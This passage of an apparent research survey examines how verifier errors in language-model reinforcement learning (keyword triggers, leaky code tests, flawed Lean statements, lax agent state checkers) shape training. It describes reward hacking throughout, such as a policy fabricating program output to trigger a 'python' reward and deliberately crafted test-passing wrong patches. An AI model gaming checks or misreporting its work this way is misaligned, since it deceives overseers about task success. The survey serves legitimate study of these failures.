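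Lv and colleagues expected errors on individual attempts to do little except slow training. Plesner and colleagues found that these errors did more harm than reversing the rewards for a whole group of attempts. At a 10% error rate, the model's best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards. However, Plesner and colleagues ran the individual version only twice.

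In all these experiments, the errors in the reward were picked at random again each time a question came up, but a real test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct. A *systematic* error depends on something else about the task or the attempt, such as its format or a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

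The formula fails for exploitable errors because it treats error rates as fixed. For example, a verifier might be perfect except that it accepts any attempt containing a certain word, which appears in 10% of wrong attempts. J starts at 0.9, which looks excellent. But training makes the word more common, because attempts containing it always pass. The false positive rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards 0. Once every attempt contains the word, all attempts get the same reward and learning stops.

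Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward, and measured accuracy on 500 new sums with a perfect checker. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2% at the sampling settings used in training.

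| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
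| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had very different effects because the two words tend to appear in different kinds of answers. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually solved the sum correctly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and presented made-up output as if it had run the code.

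Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would have received from a perfect verifier. It is positive if the trigger tends to accompany correct answers and negative if it tends to accompany wrong ones. They trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before training, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of attempts and had a negative conditional advantage. Rewarding it left accuracy at 2%, with the model repeating its instructions. The phrase "to the result" was about as common but had a positive conditional advantage, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of attempts. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

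Whether an error can be exploited therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it.

The effect of an error also depends on how consistently the verifier makes it. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This is probably because correct answers were still rewarded every time, so they earned more reward on average than wrong answers with the keyword. When the verifier accepts the keyword every time, both earn the same reward, and the keyword is easier to produce.

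A verifier's initial error rate can lead to overestimates or underestimates of how much a model will learn. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the verifier that accepted approximately correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the true value. This reduced initial false positives but made training worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false negative rate started near 100%, so J was close to 0 and the formula predicted almost no learning. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

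The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model. However, all of these errors were introduced deliberately, and the task was arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi cite similar collapses with language-model judges, some of which approve stock phrases that contain no answer.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied existing errors in MBPP, a widely used set of tests. MBPP has about three tests per task, so few that some wrong programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding it for passing the original tests in one condition and the extra ones in the other. Each condition had five runs, and Zhang registered the main comparison in advance.

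Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original, weaker tests. Zhang used the extra tests to score both sets of models on tasks held out from training. The models trained on the weaker tests were 0.20 points behind, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. Both sets had improved by a few points over their starting point. The additional training reward came from easier marking, not greater ability, but the weaker tests did no detectable harm.

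Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.57% were wrong, making them genuine false positives. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests. In two other model families, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

Even so, the policy did not learn to produce more wrong programs that pass. Their share stayed roughly flat, including when Zhang extended training to 800 steps, and the untrained models had already made the same kinds of mistake. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, they get the same advantage, so the update does not favour the wrong one. The greater danger is a group in which every passing program is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

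The keyword "Python" also earned the same reward as a correct answer, yet it came to dominate the model's answers. This may have happened because the keyword worked on every sum, so each false success made the next one more likely. By contrast, a gap in one MBPP task's tests rewards a particular bug that may not help on the next task.

Zhang's results cover models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs, so they do not show that leaky tests are harmless for larger models or longer runs. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), adding unfiltered coding problems, some with tests that accepted wrong solutions, led to a sudden drop in test accuracy midway through training. The unfiltered problems may have had other faults, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of leaky tests.

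A wrong answer key is another error that repeats every time a question appears. In a 2026 study, Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with wrong answers the model itself had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier work had found a drop of only about 5% with entirely wrong keys. According to an article from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), the drop was smaller because a significant portion of the supposedly wrong answers in that earlier work were correct.

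### Correcting for a noisy verifier

If errors are random and their rates are known, replacing each reward r with (r − a)/J removes the bias. This is called a *backward correction*. For the verifier in the worked example, a pass becomes 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a rejection becomes −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. Correct attempts then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong attempts an average of 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Dividing by J also magnifies random variation, by a factor of ten when J is 0.1.

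The correction adds no information about any individual attempt. If the error rates are the same for every task, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, and Egashira and colleagues describe one such method as effectively a change in the learning rate. GRPO's division by σ would cancel this factor, so the correction has to be applied after that division.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and corrected for them during training. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. A *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a version by Cai and colleagues that estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the main verifier wrongly rejected certain formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to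 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both methods assume that an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even when it was given the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable false positive. In the "python" experiment, a correction based on the initial error rates would soon have been out of date.

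Other remedies change the verdicts. TinyV, another method in the survey, uses a small model to review answers that a fixed rule has rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But it can correct only false negatives, and its developers did not report how many wrong answers it accepted.

Weak tests can be found before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count closely predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives. The method needs a stronger set of tests to compare against, which many tasks do not have.

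Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and provided no training signal, so the model was in effect learning only from the steps that used the perfect verifier.

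Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies, of which only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no studies of how verifier errors affect training on agent tasks.

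## Checking results by program: answers, proofs, code tests and system state

In most of the training experiments above, researchers planted the errors. Auditors study the errors of existing checkers by collecting attempts whose correctness they can establish in another way, then counting the wrong verdicts. They have audited programs that match answers, check formal proofs, test code and inspect the state of a computer system. These programs rarely miscalculate. Most wrong verdicts occur because the program checks something different from what the task requires.

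### Matching answers

An answer checker takes a model's response and a reference answer, and returns 1 or 0. It first *extracts* the final answer, usually from a box or a closing phrase specified in the prompt. It then *normalises* both answers by removing meaningless differences, such as extra spaces. Finally, it tests whether they are *equivalent*, by comparing them as text, as numbers within a tolerance or as algebraic expressions.

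Each stage can introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on training an open reasoning model, warns that converting the reference answer into the checker's internal form can change the answer, and that Math-Verify, a popular checker from Hugging Face, can misjudge problems with several answers.

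*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect on questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). The main comparison ran three common checkers on answers from one strong open model. In mathematics, the checkers' *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99. Their average *recall*, the share of correct answers accepted, was only 0.86 to 0.93. The table shows recall for each set, including one that covers physics, finance and other subjects.

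| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

In one wrongly rejected answer, the model gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. In another, the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4". Outside mathematics, answers vary more in their units and wording, which fixed rules handle badly.

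The precision is high partly because the model being tested is strong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker has a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.99. It accepts 744 correct answers and about 8 of the 200 wrong ones, so its false positive rate is about 4%. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were correct, precision would drop to about a third at the same error rates.

Recall was lower on answers from strong models than on those from weak ones, probably because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. If the same happens within a training run, the checker will reject more correct answers as the policy improves. Huang and colleagues found that rejecting correct answers made training less effective. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks when they trained it with the Hugging Face checker alone. When a small language model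 re-examined every rejected answer, the average rose to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four answer checkers without using labels. It rewrote each of 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change its meaning, then tested whether the checkers accepted the rewritten versions. They accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of them. The two lowest rates came from two settings of Math-Verify, one for plain expressions and one for LaTeX, which disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers.

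Most of the failures came from trivial edits. Changes to spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of those in the LaTeX setting, which could accept an expression but reject the same one with a full stop added. Such edits made up about half of the test cases, probably far more than in real responses. The LaTeX setting accepted about 97% of all other rewrites. This helps explain why Math-Verify did better in the study by Huang and colleagues, which used answers written by models. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the four percentages do not cover exactly the same cases.

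The checker with the 87.3% figure returned no verdict on the other 12.7% because it crashed or timed out. It also produced systematic false positives because its tolerance was a fixed fraction of the reference value. When the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one. That kind of tolerance suits physical measurements but not counting problems.

A test of equivalence is unreliable if the reference is wrong. BIRD is a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) reports that a manual review of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks found errors in 68. The BIRD team later updated the benchmark by hand, but changed only 21 of the 68.

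### Checking formal proofs

Lean avoids the problem of equivalent answers by requiring a complete argument in a formal language. It takes a theorem statement and a proof, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules. A lucky guess without a valid proof gets no credit. A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement, but the kernel cannot check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

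*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions, with just over 10,000 statements in total. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings and could prove a fault for 398 of them, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Neither number counts distinct faults, because many versions share the same problems and one statement can trigger several warnings. More than half of the proven faults (208) came from one benchmark, ProverBench.

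Many warnings concerned arithmetic. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something else in Lean. Some translations omitted part of the problem, such as a request to determine when an inequality becomes an equality. An early version of one combinatorics problem had hypotheses that contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed.

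These faults can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements that were impossible to prove. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where some statements were weaker than the problems they came from, pass rates fell after the statements were repaired.

In GRPO training, a formal statement that cannot be proved only wastes compute, because every attempt fails. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because the policy is rewarded for proving something easier. For example, Harmonic's system Aristotle gave a valid proof for Erdős problem 124, but the formal statement was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended.

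The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 could make a proof appear successful even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker called comparator.

Mathematicians can read the formal statement of a single important theorem and confirm that it matches what they mean. But a training set may contain thousands of statements, many translated by a language model. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that translates a model's answers into Lean and tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, even though a proof checker made the final decision.

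### Testing code

SWE-bench turns past repairs to open-source Python projects into tasks. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The checker applies the patch and runs the project's tests, including some that failed before the developers' repair. The patch passes if all the required tests pass. The developers' repair, called the *gold patch*, is the reference solution.

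Tests check behaviour only on the inputs they try, so they can miss faults. They can also reject a good patch by requiring a detail the task didn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified. A year later, researchers found that tests for 26 of the 500 still accepted wrong patches.

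Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for such gaps by using Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches intended to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. The first version of the paper reported success on 14 tasks, or 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi give as 28.5%. But on three of the 14, the only passing patches were the correct fix, so the revised figure is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

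The rate depends on which model looks for differences in behaviour from the gold patch. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it averaged 57.8%, or 32.0% when the model could not see part of the gold patch. These figures include harmless differences. If only differences on inputs described in the task count, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. All 49 tasks came from only two projects.

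How often ordinary attempts pass when they should fail matters more for training. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding model. All differed textually from the reference fix. 19.4% also behaved differently from it on a case described in the task, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The rate of wrong fixes in a second training set, R2E-Gym, was 5.4%. No person checked these judgments, and a second model's review of the first set would have raised its rate from 6.9% to about 10%.

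One possible remedy is to have a language model write more tests, but many of those tests are faulty too. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the gold patch. Some had the wrong import path, and at least one required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Running each new test on the gold patch exposes such mistakes, but a test that accepts the gold patch may also accept the wrong one. In one run, a language-model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, he found they had repaired only one.

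Results were much better when Rajan kept only tests that accepted the gold patch and rejected the wrong one. This produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first training set. Failing an extra test is weak evidence by itself that a program is wrong. In the MBPP study described earlier, Zhang first put the share of truly wrong programs at 68.84%, but revised classification rules brought it below half.

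By 2026, tests that rejected correct solutions had become a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified. Rajan reports that an OpenAI audit found such tests in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because of these tests and because models had seen some of the problems in training. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, since the audit covered hard tasks and a task whose tests reject correct solutions tends to look hard. But as models solve the sound tasks, faulty ones make up a growing share of those that remain, so further gains become a weaker measure of ability.

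Its successors have also needed repairs. SWE-bench Pro's team spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tested 100 tasks from the repaired version and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This is stricter than passing tests, because a maintainer can reject working code that is hard to read or duplicates something already in the project. But the decision to merge is partly a matter of judgment, so the grade depends on how well the grader reflects the maintainer's judgment.

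### Inspecting the state an agent leaves behind

An agent can report that it has cancelled a booking when it has not. A state checker therefore compares the database, files or settings after the run with a target state. It usually ignores how the agent got there, so different routes to the same result pass. Its designer must decide how much of the state to compare, because comparing everything fails runs over harmless differences, while comparing only what the user asked to change can miss damage elsewhere.

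*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The agent must request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a run that sends one of them twice also passes, because the tests match each new request to a person who owes money and never count the requests.

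Abrich deliberately altered correct runs and found duplicates that passed the checker in all six tasks built from two templates. An added check on the number of new records caught all six and still accepted every correct run. In WorkArena, where agents fill in business forms, the checker, when run once after submission, passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in a field that the task did not mention. Neither benchmark's checker passed a harmful omission or wrong value. Abrich handpicked the edits, so the results do not show how often agents make such mistakes, but agents do sometimes repeat an action when unsure whether it worked. Three published training methods use AppWorld tasks that include the dinner template. Under their rewards, a duplicate request would score as well as a correct run, so training would not discourage it.

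Checkers that compare more of the state have the opposite problem. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed complete runs on several benchmarks for tool-calling agents. On BFCL v4, which compares the state of simulated tools, the experts disagreed with 40 of 200 official verdicts. Some runs had failed because of punctuation or differences in fields unrelated to the request.

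The experts also disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Eight of the 11 were failures that should have been passes. In one, the customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent changed the database correctly and answered $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations at $402 and $306. The run failed because the checker searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In a run that passed but should have failed, the customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing the returns. The checker had no rule requiring a return and accepted the unchanged database.

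*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs by agents operating websites and desktop software, all of which official checkers had marked as failed. Two language models judged every run, and people reviewed 104, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Successes wrongly failed | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
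| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. One WebArena agent had correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker did not recognise the answer. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The samples are small, and because the review covered only failures, it could not detect runs that had passed wrongly. The review found no wrongly failed runs in WorkArena, which is therefore compatible with the unrequested changes that Abrich found.

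The OSWorld runs used OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, so correction had not removed every fault. WebArena has a corrected version too. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), 176 of the original tasks tested only whether the answer contained a given piece of text, which can accept a wrong answer that happens to include the right words. Another 45 required an exact match, which can reject a correct answer over its phrasing. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) says the corrected version, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and reference answers and fully deterministic checks. It contains 812 tasks, but 23 were unusable in the evaluation for *Web$hell* (2026) because the Wikipedia data they needed could no longer be downloaded.

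Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a command line, had similar problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to 28 tasks, about a third of version 2.0. In 57% of these, the checker did not match the instructions. For example, one task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its checker failed any run that changed the database file at all, although the instructions did not forbid this. The repaired version states the restriction. The other 43% depended on software packages or web pages that had since changed.

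Audits before training can also miss faults that a policy later encounters. *Avalon-M1* (2026) checked its training environments in advance but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. One public collection included tasks with empty problem statements, and another lacked reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

### What decides the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's tendency to reject good work or accept bad work depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its verifier family. The state checkers, for example, all inspect the result of a run, but BFCL fails good runs because it compares too much, while AppWorld passes bad ones because it compares too little. Making a checker stricter often replaces one error with the other, and both errors slow training by lowering J.

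The evidence on how a check's author affects its errors is less consistent. Model-written tests rejected the gold patch in most of Rajan's cases. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that model-written verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. But in *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a state-checking script for each computer task, and these scripts often erred in both directions. They accepted 16.9% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, 25.9% on OSWorld and 21.7% on ScienceBoard, and rejected between 15% and 28% of successful ones. J was therefore between about 0.5 and 0.7.

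The two studies used different kinds of failed attempts, which may explain much of the difference. Many of those in *Veritas* were artificial, such as an empty patch or a correct patch with one line missing. Sun and colleagues used real agent runs, where a failure can be harder to spot. For example, an edit may appear on the screen without having been saved. Both studies assumed the benchmarks' checkers were correct, although Zhang and colleagues first removed tasks on which those checkers failed a series of tests.

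The quality of a verifier also depends on the software around the model that writes it. Zhang and colleagues had seven general-purpose coding agents, all running the same model, write verifiers for τ²-bench. Agreement with the official verdicts ranged from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.73. The researchers' own system reached 0.79 with that model. It tells the model exactly what evidence the verifier will receive, and gives the database's final state priority over what the agent being judged claims to have done.

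## Rewarding steps or results in mathematical reasoning

An answer checker accepts a correct number even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this is an error depends on the designer's aim. It is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters. Much of the disagreement over step rewards arises because some researchers measure answers and others measure reasoning.

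### The first comparison, on school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was the first broad comparison of the two approaches. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. The *final-answer error* is the share of problems the model answered wrongly. The *trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

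In the most outcome-based method, the model saw five worked examples and then wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers trained it to imitate the solutions with the right answer, and repeated the sampling and training for up to five rounds. In the most process-based method, the model learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, so "process" here meant examples to copy, not scores for steps. At test time, each model gave its most common answer from 96 samples.

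The final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the outcome method and 22.3% for the process method. The trace error rates differed more, at 19.8% and 11.4%. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day for two days and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

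The trace error rates are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. If only mistakes that both raters marked count, the rate is 7.9% for the outcome method and 4.8% for the other method. If a mark from either rater is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. But the outcome method needed far less supervision, a few tokens per question instead of hundreds.

Uesato and colleagues then trained two scorers, one on final answers and the other on 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake. The table shows the results when each scorer picked the final answer, with and without a further round of reinforcement learning against that scorer. All four models had first been trained to imitate the human-written solutions.

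| Scorer | Reinforcement learning | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on results | No | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Trained on steps | No | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Trained on results | Yes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Trained on steps | Yes | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The step labels made almost no difference. One reason may be that the scorer trained on results had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They expect less agreement outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can lead to a good result. The experiment's design also made a small difference more likely, since the step scorer started as a copy of the scorer trained on results and had few labels to learn from.

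### Human step labels for picking solutions

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from MATH. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They mostly saw wrong solutions that the current scorer had rated highly, because these exposed its errors.

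The resulting scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies the estimates. A ten-step solution with 0.98 for every step scores 0.82. If one of those steps gets 0.3 instead, the solution scores 0.25.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a step-trained scorer and an outcome-trained scorer each chose one. The step-trained scorer chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained scorer and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained scorer was correct on 72.9%, the outcome-trained scorer on 63.8% and the majority vote on 61.3%.

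This experiment tested how well a scorer could select among sampled solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not adapt to the scorer. The result therefore shows only that step labels produced a better scorer for a fixed model's solutions, although it is often cited as evidence for step rewards in training.

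The two scorers had also been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, better-controlled comparison. They trained small scorers on identical sets of solutions, using their large step scorer in place of human labellers. Some small scorers were trained on its labels for individual steps, some on its labels for whole solutions, and others on final-answer checks. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Because the whole-solution labels also rejected correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, such lucky answers cannot explain all of the step labels' advantage.

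Lightman and colleagues point to the amount of data to explain why rewarding steps helped here and not on GSM8K, since their results suggest that a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels. The harder problems may matter too, because when most attempts contain a mistake, learning that another one is wrong adds little compared with learning where it went wrong.

Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening problems.

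### Making step labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with a second model, the *completer*, which finishes a solution several times from each step. The step's *soft label* is the share of completions that are correct. Its *hard label* is 1 if at least one completion is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an adult ticket costs $12 and a child's ticket costs half as much, and the problem asks for the total for two adults and three children. The right answer is $42. A model writes the four steps below, and the completer continues the solution eight times from each one.

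| Step | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's ticket costs $6. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Three children pay $18. | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Two adults pay $20. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| The total is $38. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The third step is false, yet its hard label is 1 because one completion corrected the mistake. The opposite error happens on difficult problems. If the completer can finish the problem from a valid step only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail about 66% of the time and the step gets a 0. The labels therefore measure a particular model's chance of succeeding from a given point, not whether the step is valid, though that chance usually falls after a mistake.

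To check the automatic labels, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More completions made them less accurate, because at least one was more likely to reach the right answer by luck after a wrong step. The sample was small, and accuracy could be lower on competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K.

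They also used the scorer for reinforcement learning, with the older method that GRPO simplified. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Model | Test | Before | Outcome-trained scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

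Step rewards outperformed result rewards by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But both rewards came from learned scorers, and none of the reinforcement learning runs used the answer check directly as the reward. The comparison therefore leaves open whether step rewards would beat RLVR, which does use the check directly and later became standard.

Before training, choosing among Mistral's solutions with the step scorer was more accurate on MATH-500 than a majority vote (37.3% versus 35.1%), but after training it was less accurate (41.1% versus 42.3%). Wang and colleagues think the scorer was no longer good enough to judge the improved model.

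More recent papers take labels from other sources. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that labels from completions only infer a step's quality from final results. It uses a symbolic prover to construct flawed chains of reasoning whose first error is at a known position. These labels do measure validity, but only for reasoning that the prover can represent. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) takes its labels from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of its network. The more confident the model is in this routing, the higher the step's label. This avoids generating completions, but the model can be confident even when it is wrong. The resulting scorer finds the weakest step in a solution so that the model can rewrite the solution from that point, which is another use outside training.

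### Rewarding progress

A soft label of 0.875 looks like a good reward, but much of it may come from earlier steps, or from the problem being easy. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the *change* in the chance of success instead:

progress of a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it

If the completer in the ticket example solves the problem from scratch in six of eight tries, the starting chance of success is 0.75, and the four steps make progress of +0.125, +0.125, −0.875 and −0.125. The false step now gets nearly all the blame. The two sound steps earn credit even though the attempt failed, whereas an outcome reward would discourage all four steps equally. Progress can therefore provide a signal on hard problems where every attempt in a GRPO group fails.

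The sum of the four numbers is −0.75, which is the final result (0) minus the starting chance. A policy can't raise this sum by adding steps that leave its chance of success unchanged. If the reward were the chance itself, each extra step from a promising position would earn another high score. Setlur and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded the chance of success under a strong model, and the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that a policy optimal for such a reward can fall short of the best true score by at least a third of the maximum. They also prove that rewarding progress, measured under any model, leaves the best policy unchanged.

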